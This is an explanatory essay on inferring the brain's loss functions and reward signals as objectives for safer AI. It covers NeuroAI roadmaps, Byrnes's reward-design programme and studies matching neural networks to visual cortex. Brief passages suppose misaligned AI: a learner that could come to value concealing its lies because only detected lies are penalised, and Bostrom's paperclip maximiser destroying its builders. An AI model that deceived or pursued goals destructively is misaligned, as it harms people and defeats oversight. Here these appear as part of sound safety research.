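# Inferring the brain's loss functions and reward signals as a source of objectives for safe AI

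## What does it mean to say that the brain has a loss function or a reward function?

A loss function, or objective function, is a quantity that a learning system reduces or increases as it learns, such as its error in predicting the next input. A reward function assigns a number to what happens to a learner, and the learner comes to seek what scores high and avoid what scores low. Engineers write these functions down before training an AI system. Some neuroscientists and AI safety researchers think that brains learn from the same kind of objectives, although nobody wrote them down. They propose to identify those objectives, select and edit the useful ones, and train AI on them. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists this among several ways neuroscience might make AI safer, and Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has spent years on a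 version of it.

The proposal needs the brain to have objectives that someone could find. People who say that it does can mean quite different things.

### Objective, learning rule, architecture and data

An artificial neural network can be described by its objective, its architecture and its learning rule. If the network learns to predict the next frame of a video, its objective might be the squared difference between the predicted frame and the actual one. Its architecture is the pattern of possible connections between units, and its learning rule determines how each connection changes after an error. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) argued in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* that neuroscientists should think about the brain in these terms (they write "cost function" for loss function), and Blake Richards and colleagues made the three parts into a general framework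 for the field in 2019. Training data is a fourth part, which Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) treat in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* as another influence on what a network becomes. For example, two children with the same innate equipment speak different languages because they heard different languages.

One can change any of these parts without changing the others. The crudest learning rule "twiddles" a single connection, keeps the change if the loss falls, reverses it if the loss rises, and then moves on to the next connection. Backpropagation, the standard rule in AI, uses the network's layered structure to calculate how sensitive the loss is to every connection, and adjusts them all together. Both rules reduce the same loss, but the first is far too slow for a large network. Byrnes, in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, gives an example in which only the reward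 changes. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the two signs were swapped, training would produce a player that is very good at losing.

Anyone inferring a mature brain's objective has to account for the other three parts, because a different architecture or upbringing might have the same effect on the neurons as a different objective.

### Loss, reward and fitness

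The loss that may train the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, is probably not a reward. Marblestone and colleagues describe a simple version in which a network predicts its next sensory input and learns from the difference between the prediction and what arrives. This error has as many components as the input, so it indicates which parts of the prediction were wrong and in which direction. A reward is a single number that marks an outcome as good or bad without indicating what the learner should have done instead.

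Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, separated reward-driven learning from learning without reward in mice. They recorded up to 90,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex while some mice learned visual tasks and others saw the same stimuli without any reward. Most of the changes in the cortex appeared in both groups. Only the mice that learned the task developed a signal that ramped up in anticipation of reward, in one region towards the front of the visual cortex. Much visual learning therefore seems to happen without reward, although the experiment doesn't show which loss drives it.

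The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had described such a division in *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012), where he guessed that animals very likely learn from both a predictive criterion and a reward criterion. There may be more than two. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that different brain areas reduce different losses and that these losses change as the animal grows up, so "the brain's loss function" is shorthand for what may be a large and changing collection. They point to the indigo bunting, a migratory bird that memorises the pattern of the night sky while still in the nest, long before it has to navigate by it. A general-purpose learner has no particular reason to pick out the constellations from everything else in view, so evolution must have given the bird something more specific to learn from.

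Evolutionary fitness, roughly an organism's success in reproducing, is not itself one of the things the brain rewards. Natural selection acts on populations over generations, which is too slow for an individual to learn from. Marblestone, in a later essay for the magazine Asterisk, points out that an animal that had to learn from the reward for survival would be dead before it could learn. Evolution instead built intermediate rewards for things like food, warmth, play and exploration. Fitness explains why those rewards exist, which is why Doerig and colleagues can speak of "fitness" as a higher objective with others beneath it. But the rewards can stop promoting fitness when the surroundings change. Food stays rewarding to some extent even when a person has eaten enough, which made sense when the next meal was uncertain. Mineault and colleagues note that some people blame this, together with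 the abundance of very palatable food, for the obesity epidemic.

### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with rewards, and a trip to the kitchen can illustrate most of its vocabulary. A thirsty woman sits at her desk with a glass of lukewarm water. To drink cold water, she has to walk into the corridor and then into the kitchen. Each situation she can be in (desk, corridor, kitchen) is a state, and each thing she can do there is an action. Suppose drinking the lukewarm water gives her a reward of 5, drinking the cold water gives her 10, and walking gives her 0.

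A discount factor, usually written γ, sets how much less a reward counts when it comes later. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its full value, and a reward two steps away for 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. From the desk, the cold water is two steps away and worth 8.1, more than the 5 for the drink in front of her, so she gets up. If she were less patient, with a γ of 0.6, the cold water would be worth only 3.6 and she would drink what is in front of her.

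The value of a state is the total discounted reward that a learner can expect from that state on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the present step and r₁ the reward at the next. A value function is the learner's estimate of this total for every state. For the patient woman, the kitchen has a value of 10, the corridor 9 and the desk 8.1. The corridor has a high value even though nothing rewarding ever happens in it. If she reaches the kitchen and finds the tap dry, her estimate drops sharply. A reward prediction error measures this disappointment as the reward received plus the change in estimated value. Many learning algorithms use this error to correct the value function, and many neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons broadcast something like it.

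### Innate rewards, learned rewards and goals

The woman's brain has to produce the 10 itself, whereas in the textbook picture the environment supplies the reward. If she had just drunk a litre of water, her brain would produce something close to zero. Mineault and colleagues list several ways the brain's rewards differ from the textbook picture: they arise inside the animal, they have many components (food, water, sleep, sex, affection and others), many of them shrink or turn unpleasant as the animal gets more, and they change over a lifetime. Any function that describes them has to take the state of the body as an input.

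The genome specifies some of these rewards, such as relief of thirst, which researchers call innate or primary. Byrnes locates their source mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, old structures deep in the brain that form most of what he calls the steering subsystem. Other things, such as money, become rewarding through experience and are called learned or secondary rewards.

How the second kind grows out of the first is an open question, and "learned reward" could mean at least two things. Money might work like the corridor. The value function rates it highly because it leads to food and other goods, while the reward function never changes. Or the brain might learn to compute something new and feed the result into its reward circuits, as songbirds appear to do. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises. Its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when its own song comes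 out better than expected, and fire less when it comes out worse. Brain areas shaped by learning supply the comparison with the tutor's song. Mineault and colleagues suspect that human tastes and cultural values may arise in a similar way. If so, a complete list of innate rewards would not be enough to work out what a particular adult finds rewarding, because that also depends on who taught them.

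A reward signal also differs from a goal. The signal is an event in the brain that changes what the animal learns. A goal is something the animal represents and acts to bring about, and it may match the signal only loosely. Byrnes gives an example from AI design. A penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, since it can only follow lies that somebody detects. A learner trained this way might come to value honesty or concealment, and the reward function alone does not determine which. People's goals can also conflict with their reward signals, as when someone gives up smoking even though their brain rewards cigarettes.

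### A literal signal or a useful description

Almost any process can be described as optimisation. Physicists describe a planet's motion as minimising a quantity called action, though the planet doesn't calculate it. Eli Sennesh, one of six researchers in a debate that Sensorimotor AI (2026) wrote up, pointed out that any stable dynamical system can be rewritten as moving towards lower values of some function. Saying only that the brain minimises something is therefore almost uninformative. Researchers need to find which function it minimises and how it does so.

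Marblestone and colleagues saw this difficulty and made the stronger claim that the brain has machinery for determining how each neuron contributed to an outcome and adjusting it accordingly. They also claim that evolution shaped further machinery for specifying which losses the brain's networks reduce. If they are right, an objective is physically implemented in a circuit that produces the signal, and an experimenter who altered that circuit would change what the rest of the brain learns.

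Much biological learning falls between the empty claim and the strong one. In Hebbian plasticity, connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. Some forms of it pick out the main directions in which the input varies, which is mathematically equivalent to minimising the error in reconstructing the input from a compressed summary. An engineer could expect an artificial network trained on reconstruction error to pick out the same features. But no neuron needs to measure that error, and the circuit has no error signal that an experimenter could turn up or down. *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* (2025) suggests that even biological rules that don't obviously reduce a loss may be the best available under constraints such as decaying synapses. Results like this make it easier to assign an objective to a brain, which both helps and hinders attempts to discover the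 objective it actually has.

Some authors reject the idea that the brain has a loss function. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) denies that the brain has a unified cost function or any central controller that could broadcast one, and adds that organisms evolved to survive and reproduce, not to minimise abstract losses. The first objection counts against a single global loss minimised by ordinary backpropagation, but not against the many local losses that Marblestone and colleagues describe. The second confuses evolution with learning, since selection for survival could produce an animal that learns by reducing prediction errors.

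### Do brains do reinforcement learning?

Reward has drawn more controversy than loss. The six researchers in the Sensorimotor AI debate estimated how much of biological behaviour standard reinforcement learning explains, and their answers ranged from about 10% to 30%. Adam Lowet, who defends the approach, gave one of the lower estimates. He observed that the basal ganglia, the structures most closely associated with it, make up 1.5% of the human brain's volume, and that much of life has little to do with maximising anything: "Sometimes I'm just walking." The estimates are guesses, and volume is a poor guide to influence, since a small structure could direct the learning of a large one. Still, the advocate's estimate was strikingly close to the critics'.

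Sennesh objects to the concept of reward itself. In Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 1* (2025), he argued that the environment does not supply reward, and that animals are better understood as keeping close to a desirable trajectory than as accumulating reward. A theorem in economics guarantees that some function describes any agent who chooses coherently, but it doesn't show how a brain would compute that function. Sennesh wants quantities with physical units, such as the net energy a foraging animal gains per minute. When the moderator remarked that this sounded a lot like the value function Sennesh had proposed to abolish, he agreed. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) similarly derives signals of good and bad from the organism's regulation of its own body. These views are closer to a reward function that takes the body into account than the rhetoric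 suggests, because one can always define reward as the reduction of a distance from a set point.

Anne Collins, another of the six, has an objection based on data. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets covering 594 people. In the main task, participants learned by trial and error which of three actions went with each image. With two or three images to learn, they avoided repeating their mistakes. With six, most groups repeated an earlier mistake about as often as they chose the other wrong action, which should not happen if they lowered their estimate of an action after every failure. The best-fitting model combined a working memory that tracks outcomes but soon forgets them with a slow habit process that strengthens whatever the person did, right or wrong. The habit process alone performs at chance, but the two together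 look like reinforcement learning because working memory gets the right action chosen often enough for habit to strengthen it. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) also found, in a large set of human data, that models which only adjust a single reward estimate up and down leave out the richer memories people use.

Byrnes thinks that much of the quarrel over whether the brain does reinforcement learning is about how broadly to define the term. He grants that the brain does not use the algorithms that AI researchers currently publish under that label. But psychologists used the term first, for something like Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* states as the rule that an action leading to reward becomes more likely in future. He thinks brains plainly do reinforcement learning in that broad sense.

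His reply answers much of Sennesh's complaint, since Byrnes also thinks the brain computes reward for itself. It does less to answer Collins, whose slow process breaks the law of effect, even if the person as a whole obeys it. Her results concern the learning rule, however, and the people in her experiments still had to register "correct" as better than "incorrect" for their working memory to help them learn. Some of the best evidence on the other side also concerns the learning rule. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports that work in mice traced the calculation of prediction errors to a circuit of two cell types, and quotes the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw's view that how the brain sets a reward's value remains unclear. Researchers may be able to find the brain's rewards without first settling how it learns from them. But a researcher who infers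 those rewards from choices or from dopamine has to assume a learning rule, and if Collins is right, the usual assumption is wrong for at least some human learning.

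## Why look in the brain for an AI's objectives?

Mineault and colleagues think the brain is worth searching for an AI's objectives, even though a developer could write new ones, because humans are the only known generally intelligent agents and can cooperate. They also think objectives are easier to transfer to a machine than other parts of the brain. An architecture or learning rule that suits neurons may not suit a computer chip, but a loss function specifies what to learn without specifying the hardware.

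Copying an objective may also work better than copying behaviour. An AI that imitates a careful driver's movements has no example to follow on a kind of road the driver never used, but an AI with the driver's objectives could work out what to do there.

### Three routes to the brain's objectives

Mineault and colleagues' roadmap discusses three ways of finding objectives for AI in the brain. In one, which starts from the cortex, researchers train artificial networks on various tasks, compare the networks' internal activity with brain recordings, and infer which objective shaped each region. Developers could then train AI on the same objective, in the hope that its perception stays reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Some current vision systems mistake a cow on a beach for a camel because they rely on the background, which people rarely do.

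Another approach is to study the brain's reward circuits and write down the reward function itself, using people's and animals' choices, dopamine signals and maps of the wiring. Mineault and colleagues found surprisingly little research on how the brain encodes its innate rewards. Most human studies use gambling games and similar tasks that isolate a single mechanism, which reveal little about why people want company or care for their children.

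The remaining route is to catalogue evolutionarily old drives by comparing brain anatomy across mammals, and then build or simulate agents that have them. The roadmap recommends this route but hardly develops it.

### Which drives to keep

For all of these routes, Mineault and colleagues propose screening the drives researchers find, implementing the useful ones and discarding those behind aggression, power-seeking and sycophancy. They accept that a naive replica of the brain would reproduce flaws such as people's tendency to wage war and favour their own group. Copying an exemplary person wouldn't solve this, since a replica with different experiences might turn out differently, as identical twins sometimes do.

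They add that the right values for an AI may differ from human values. They would rather give AI a role that complements ours, because two parties that compete within the same niche can end up in conflict, or one can come to dominate the other. For example, a desire for status may be tolerable in a person, but an AI with the same desire would be another competitor for status.

Neuroscience can't determine which drives an AI should have. A study of the hypothalamus might show how aggression works, but developers who leave aggression out are relying on a moral judgement they already hold.

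### The paperclip argument

To show why the selected drives would help, Mineault and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. In this thought experiment, a superintelligent AI has the single goal of making paperclips, and it breaks down everything on Earth for material, including the people who built it. They argue that rewards derived from human ones would probably lead to a very different outcome:

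- An AI with prosocial rewards would want to avoid causing massive suffering.
- An AI that was cautious in exploring would avoid drastic, irreversible changes to the world, even if it had misunderstood its instructions.
- An AI with homeostatic drives, which aim at a set point, would get less and less reward from further paperclips.

Suppose the homeostatic version of the AI has a target of 1,000 paperclips, and its reward is the amount by which each new paperclip brings it closer to that target. Each of the first 1,000 earns +1. The next one takes it further away and earns −1, so the AI has a reason to stop at 1,000. An ordinary maximiser would earn +1 for every paperclip, however many it made.

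But the argument works only if the drive for paperclips is homeostatic. An AI with a set point for its battery charge and an unlimited drive for paperclips would recharge when necessary and then go back to making paperclips. Likewise, prosocial rewards prevent the disaster only if they outweigh the reward for paperclips, however many paperclips are at stake.

Mineault and colleagues recognise that balancing objectives is difficult. Engineers usually add them together with fixed weights. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, built this way, would give a total loss of L = β₁Law₁ + β₂Law₂ + β₃Law₃, where each β sets how much a law counts. They expect that one law would dominate the others in practice. Animals seem to be much better at balancing objectives. A thirsty zebra can decide whether a drink is worth the risk of crocodiles, and the right answer depends on how thirsty it is. If animals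 are better at this, developers might need to learn how the brain trades off its drives as well as what those drives are.

### Mammalian values

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, had already suggested a starting point for an AI that learns human values. They imagine a household robot that serves the family pet for dinner because it knows the pet is nutritious but not that the family loves it. Since nobody could list everything people care about, they favour an AI that begins uncertain about human values and learns them by observing people. Such an AI still needs an initial guess, and a better guess would let it learn from fewer examples and make fewer mistakes along the way.

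Sarma and Hay informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. The mammalian part comes from the work of Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who described seven emotional systems that mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. The panic system, for example, makes a young animal distressed when it loses its caregiver and drives it back towards company. Sarma and Hay expect an AI that starts with these systems to acquire the rest of human values from human literature, films and behaviour.

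Sarma and Hay also hope that the shared foundation will make human disagreements easier to resolve. If one friend asks for Indian food because she wants spice, and another asks for Italian because he wants noodles, a Thai restaurant will satisfy both. They suggest that conflicts between cultures may often be like this. Some surely are, but people can also fight because they want the same thing. If two rivals both want to be in charge, discovering that they share this value won't resolve their conflict.

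*AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017) describes the division as "simply one possible framing of the problem." *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) offers another, which includes reward systems with specifically human elaborations for things like storytelling, gift-giving and belonging to a group. If that framing is right, studies of mice will miss some of the rewards that matter most.

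Sarma and Hay are also ambiguous about what the AI is supposed to do with mammalian values. They mostly treat these values as a first hypothesis about what people want, but elsewhere they describe the desired AI as "mammalian values merged with AI cognition," which suggests that the AI would have the values itself. The difference matters for a system like rage, because an AI that is trying to understand people needs to know that they get angry but doesn't need to get angry itself.

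### Installing the drives

Mineault and colleagues quote Byrnes's plan to reverse-engineer some of the innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, particularly those behind human social and moral intuitions, "make some edits," and install the result in an AI. For example, he would weaken or remove the circuits behind schadenfreude and perhaps strengthen those behind compassion. He thinks these two can be separated, but suspects that other good and bad instincts may be inseparable.

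His programme concerns a future AI that learns by reinforcement, somewhat as he thinks the brain does. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he writes that the source code of such an AI will have a "reward function slot" where programmers can put whatever they like. He believes that the wrong code would produce an AI that doesn't care whether people live or die, and that nobody knows the right code. Researchers have barely looked for it. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning devotes a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to maximising it.

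Byrnes looks to the brain because it seems to contain a reward function that works, at least some of the time. In a companion essay, *Reward Function Design*, he describes human social instincts as an apparent existence proof that a reward function can produce an agent that isn't ruthless. This is probably the best reason to look in the brain, because an engineer who invents a new reward function can't point to a powerful agent that it has already made kind. But the evidence comes from people with human bodies, human childhoods and roughly human abilities, and plenty of people are ruthless.

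The existence proof also depends on where human kindness comes from. Byrnes claims that all human desires, including those for friendship and justice, derive directly or indirectly from innate rewards. He gives several arguments:

- MuZero, a game-playing program, would act randomly forever if its reward were always zero. It would never start fighting for justice.
- Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate parenting and sociability, just as they have found others that orchestrate aggression.
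- A cortex that only learned to predict its inputs would know what is the case, and Byrnes agrees with David Hume that nobody can derive what ought to be from that alone.

The MuZero argument shows that a learner of this kind needs some reward, but not that the reward must be social. A desire for justice might develop from more selfish rewards in a society that punishes cheats. The rodent findings are better evidence that some of the machinery is innate and social, although a mouse's care for its pups is very different from a person's concern for justice.

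### Training signals as the missing ingredient

Adam Marblestone, who co-wrote the roadmap, argues more broadly in Asterisk that researchers have substantially mastered two of the three main ingredients of modern AI, architectures and learning rules, but have hardly explored the third, training signals. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he says that computer scientists like simple losses, such as the error in predicting the next word, but his hunch is that evolution built many specific ones into the brain.

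Patel suggested that the idea would explain how a genome of about three gigabytes can specify an intelligent brain. The genome is far too small to hold a trained network but could easily hold a thousand lines of reward code. Marblestone agreed, citing mouse brain studies that found many more distinct cell types in regions like the hypothalamus and brainstem than in the cortex. He thinks evolution needed these cell types to wire up specific innate circuits. The finding fits his hunch but doesn't establish it, because those regions also run reflexes and keep the body working, and a count of cell types doesn't show how many are involved in reward.

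Marblestone told Patel, giving what he takes to be Byrnes's view, that a few drives such as curiosity are probably enough for intelligence, but that human-like ethics requires many more. He therefore doubts that an AI would need most of the brain's rewards to become smart enough to be dangerous, or that it would pick up human decency along with intelligence. A competent paperclip maximiser seems possible to him. He sees safety as the main reason to study the steering subsystem.

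Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed a more popular version of the idea in August 2025. He suggested that developers give AI something like a maternal instinct, because a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one (Fortune, 2025). According to Entrepreneur, he said he didn't know how to do this technically. Marblestone calls the idea "wacky-sounding" but thinks Byrnes's framework could turn it into a research programme. Neuroscientists could compare the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts and look for what makes one species more caring than another.

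### What developers would take from the brain

These proposals would give an AI different things. The cortical route would supply a loss for learning representations. An AI trained on it might see or hear more as people do, but that training wouldn't make it want anything. Byrnes's proposal and the reward-circuit route would supply a reward rule, which directly shapes what the AI comes to want. Sarma and Hay's proposal, on the more cautious reading, would supply an initial guess about what humans want.

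Marblestone mainly wants a design principle. He would like to emulate how the brain teaches itself without copying it exactly. In particular, he wants to know how a fixed set of instincts can reward concepts that did not exist when those instincts evolved. Byrnes has proposed a mechanism for this. Developers who understood the principle could use it with rewards that no animal has had.

The most ambitious version, in which developers install edited human drives in a powerful AI, depends on all of the following premises:

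1. The brain learns from objectives that particular circuits implement, and evolution specified the important ones.
2. Researchers can identify those objectives from brain activity, behaviour or wiring, precisely enough to turn them into code.
3. The objectives explain much of what is good in human conduct, and culture could not have produced it without them.
4. Developers can separate the drives they want from the ones they don't.
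5. A machine with a different body, architecture and upbringing would develop similar motives from the same objectives.
6. An AI with those motives would be safe, even if it were much more capable than any human.
7. The objectives suit the kind of AI that companies actually build, and neuroscientists can find them in time.

The more modest proposals need to recover less from the brain. Someone who only wants a better loss for vision can ignore the origins of compassion. They still have to identify the right loss, though, and Mineault and colleagues report that scores on the benchmarks meant to help with this have barely changed in six years. Sarma and Hay's proposal can start from a rough account of mammalian drives if the AI will correct it by watching people. Marblestone's design principle might hold even if nobody ever recovers the exact human reward function. But the further developers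 depart from the human brain's objectives, the less they can rely on human behaviour as evidence that the result will be safe.

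## How do researchers test which objective shaped a region of cortex?

Researchers compare brain recordings with artificial networks trained on different objectives (task-optimised networks). If a network trained to name objects matches recordings from a visual area more closely than one trained to compress images, they count that as evidence that something like naming objects shaped the area.

Most of this work concerns the ventral visual stream, a chain of brain areas that people and monkeys use to recognise objects. It starts in V1, at the back of the brain, where many neurons respond to edges. It then runs through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where some neurons respond mainly to faces or chairs.

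### From a network to a score

A typical test goes like this:

1. Train networks on the candidate objectives, ideally with the same architecture and training data, and then stop all further learning.
2. Show the same images to the networks and to an animal or person, and record the responses of both.
3. For each neuron, find the weighted sum of the network's units that best matches its responses to some of the images.
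4. Use those weights to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining images.
5. Correct the result for noise in the recordings.
6. Compare the networks' scores.

The weighted sum is necessary because no single unit in the network corresponds to a particular neuron. The predicted response to an image is

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where each x is the activity of one unit, each w is its weight and b is a constant. Ridge regression, a common way of choosing the weights, minimises

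Σ(y − ŷ)² + λΣw²

where y is the recorded response and the first sum runs over the images used for fitting. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. A network can have thousands of units when the experimenters have only a few hundred images, so without some such restriction the weights could fit random noise. This squared error is only a tool for comparing the network with the brain, and nobody proposes it as the brain's own objective.

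Suppose a network has two units, and the fit gives w₁ = 3, w₂ = 1 and b = 0. The experimenters then try these weights on four new images:

| New image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Predicted response | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Chair | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Dog's face | 4 | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| Man's face | 5 | 1 | 16 | 12 |

The correlation between predicted and recorded responses is 0.6. Its square, 0.36, is the share of the variance that the network explains. But a neuron responds a little differently each time the same image is shown. If only 60% of the variance is reproducible across repeated showings, the network has explained 0.36/0.60, or 60%, of the variance that any model could explain. The median of this figure over all the recorded neurons is one common measure of the network's neural predictivity for that area.

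Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, recommend that researchers also report how well one animal's recordings predict another's, since brains differ between animals. On common benchmarks for IT and for the mouse visual cortex, the best models reach about 90% of that between-animal score. A network can therefore leave much of the variance in a monkey's IT unexplained and still predict it almost as well as another monkey's recordings do.

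### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis, the main alternative, compares a network with a brain area without fitting a map between them. Researchers measure how differently the area responds to the two images in every pair, do the same for the network, and correlate the two lists of differences. If the area responds similarly to a dog and a wolf but differently to a chair, a network with the same pattern will score well, regardless of how its individual units respond.

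Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, chose this method because some of their models had millions of units, and fitting weights for all of them would have required many more recordings. Their 96 images gave 4,560 pairs to compare. But the method counts every unit equally, so a network that contains exactly the information a brain area uses may still score badly because it also contains a lot of other information. Many researchers now combine the two methods, fitting a map first and then comparing similarity patterns.

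### Networks that name objects

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) established the approach in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques looked at thousands of images of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables on unrelated backgrounds. They then tested thousands of small networks on the same images. They drew each network's connection strengths at random instead of training them, and varied 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the range from which the strengths were drawn.

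The networks that categorised objects better also tended to predict IT better. The correlation was 0.55 when the researchers chose the settings at random, and 0.78 when they searched for settings that improved categorisation. The best networks from this search predicted IT as well as networks selected for predicting IT, although the search had used no neural data.

Yamins and colleagues then built a larger network and optimised it on different objects from different categories. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below explained 51.7% in V4, though nobody had optimised that layer to match neural responses. A model given only the category of each image predicted IT less well and V4 hardly at all, so the network had captured more than the categories.

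They concluded that evolution or development had selected the visual cortex for its performance on tasks like theirs. This is weaker than the claim that the brain learns from errors in naming objects. Evolution might have favoured animals that recognised objects well, while each young animal learned to see by reducing a different loss. The thousands of small networks also differed mainly in architecture, so they are better evidence that visual cortex is good at recognition than that any particular loss trained it.

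Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte compared 37 model representations with the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of humans and monkeys. IT separates animate from inanimate things and groups faces together, even those of different species. None of the unsupervised models reproduced these divisions. A deep network trained on more than a million labelled images came closest, and it fully explained the human data once the researchers had recombined its features to emphasise the divisions. They suggested that a model of IT might need intensive training with labels. But the difference in objective is only one possible explanation, because the network had also learned from far more images than the other models, several of which engineers had designed by hand.

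### Learning without labels

Most of these networks learn from ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs with labels that distinguish 90 breeds of dog. Infants and monkeys don't receive so many labels, or such detailed ones. Self-supervised objectives don't need labels, because they calculate a loss from the images alone.

In *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) trained a network with a contrastive objective. They gave it five versions of each photograph, with different crops and colours. The loss fell when the network's responses to the five versions moved closer together and further from its responses to other recently seen photographs. The training used no category labels, but the network still learned to respond similarly to different photographs of dogs, because dogs look alike.

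Konkle and Alvarez trained a second network with the same architecture on the same photographs, but with category labels, and compared both it and the self-supervised network with brain scans of people looking at objects. The network trained with labels was much better at categorising photographs (59% accuracy against 37% on one test) but no better at matching the brain. In the front part of the object-processing cortex, the self-supervised network accounted for 94% of the explainable variance for a set of rotated objects and the labelled network for 87%, but for a set of 72 everyday objects the figures were only 32% and 28%. The labelled network never had a significant advantage once they corrected for the number of comparisons.

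These scores come from the combined method, which fits a map before comparing similarities. With plain representational similarity analysis, the labelled network matched the same region better for the rotated objects. The tie held in most of the other comparisons, but it depended somewhat on the method.

Konkle and Alvarez also describe single-neuron recordings from monkeys, which Zhuang and colleagues published in 2021. Contrastive objectives again did as well as category labels in V1, V4 and IT. Other objectives that need no category labels did worse, including reconstructing the image, predicting the next frame of a video and adding colour to a black-and-white picture. The choice of self-supervised objective therefore mattered.

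Konkle and Alvarez suggest that the visual system may learn to tell each view from every other, and that categories emerge as a by-product. They present their networks as proof that such learning is possible, not as direct models of the brain, which seems right. Their results remove the main reason for thinking that labels must have shaped IT, but we can't tell from a tie between the two objectives which one the brain uses, if either.

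### Objectives a child could use

Most contrastive networks still learned from curated photographs, which are very unlike what a child sees. They also learned by backpropagation through the whole network, which many neuroscientists think real neurons can't do. Three papers from 2026 address one or both problems.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children. The network receives one full frame and 10% of another from a fraction of a second later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual frame, ‖f₂ − f̂₂‖². The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few visible patches of the second mostly help the network infer what has moved. Versions that hid equal amounts of both frames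 did much worse at tasks such as tracking motion and separating objects.

Aw and colleagues compared the network with human brain scans and macaque recordings. Its early layers best matched early visual areas, and its deeper layers best matched later ones. They also measured how much the match worsened when a model learned from the children's videos instead of its usual training data. In the higher visual areas, the score of V-JEPA2, a leading video model, fell by 10.4%, while their own model's score fell by 2.1% and a larger version's fell by 1.5%.

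This is good evidence that a simple predictive loss can build brain-like representations from roughly what a child sees. But a small fall doesn't mean the model fits the brain better overall. The comparison also used still images, which are a poor test of a network that specialises in motion, and the network still learned by backpropagation.

Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) studied the learning rule in *Local learning is all you need*. They started from predictive coding, the theory that each level of the cortex predicts the activity coming from below and learns from its prediction errors. Earlier networks based on the theory had matched the brain poorly. In the new network, which they trained on ordinary videos, each level learns only from its own loss. That loss falls when the level's prediction resembles the input that follows more than it resembles other inputs.

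Gütlin and colleagues tested the network on brain scans of people who had seen 515 photographs, using representational similarity analysis with adjustable weights. In each of seven visual regions, they compared it with two standard networks trained on labels. It did significantly better in 7 of the 14 comparisons and significantly worse in none. The network also did well when they kept the same kind of loss but let errors travel between levels. Local learning is therefore enough to produce this kind of match, but the match doesn't show whether the brain learns locally.

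The results give less support to classic predictive coding, in which each level subtracts the prediction from its input. Two versions of the network that did this subtraction did worse than the standard networks in 21 of 28 comparisons and better in only 2. Gütlin and colleagues think the subtraction removes predictable information that later levels need.

Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, gave a separate loss to each of three stages of a model, representing V1, V2 and V4. Each loss is based on manifold capacity, a measure of how many groups of responses a population of neurons can keep separate. Each group contains a stage's responses to successive frames of one short video, made by gradually shifting and zooming a photograph.

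To calculate the loss, they scale each response to length 1 and average the responses within each group. The average has length 1 if the responses are identical and is shorter if they differ. They then place the averages side by side in a matrix C. The loss is −‖C‖\*, the negative of the sum of C's singular values. With two videos, the lowest possible loss is −2, reached when both averages have length 1 and are at right angles. If the stage responded identically to both videos, the loss would be −1.41. If the averages were at right angles but only half as long, it would be −1. Each stage therefore learns to respond steadily to one scene and differently to different scenes. Later stages do this over larger areas and longer periods.

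Yerxa and colleagues tested the network on macaque recordings from 102 neurons in V1, 103 in V2 and 211 in V4. They fitted a linear map on some of the images and tested it on the rest, repeating this with different splits. Their network predicted responses in all three areas better than a network of similar architecture trained on labels. It did about as well as one trained to resist adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause mistakes. Letting errors travel between the stages made the predictions slightly worse. In V1, however, hand-designed filters still predicted responses better than all the trained networks.

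### Beyond object recognition in primates

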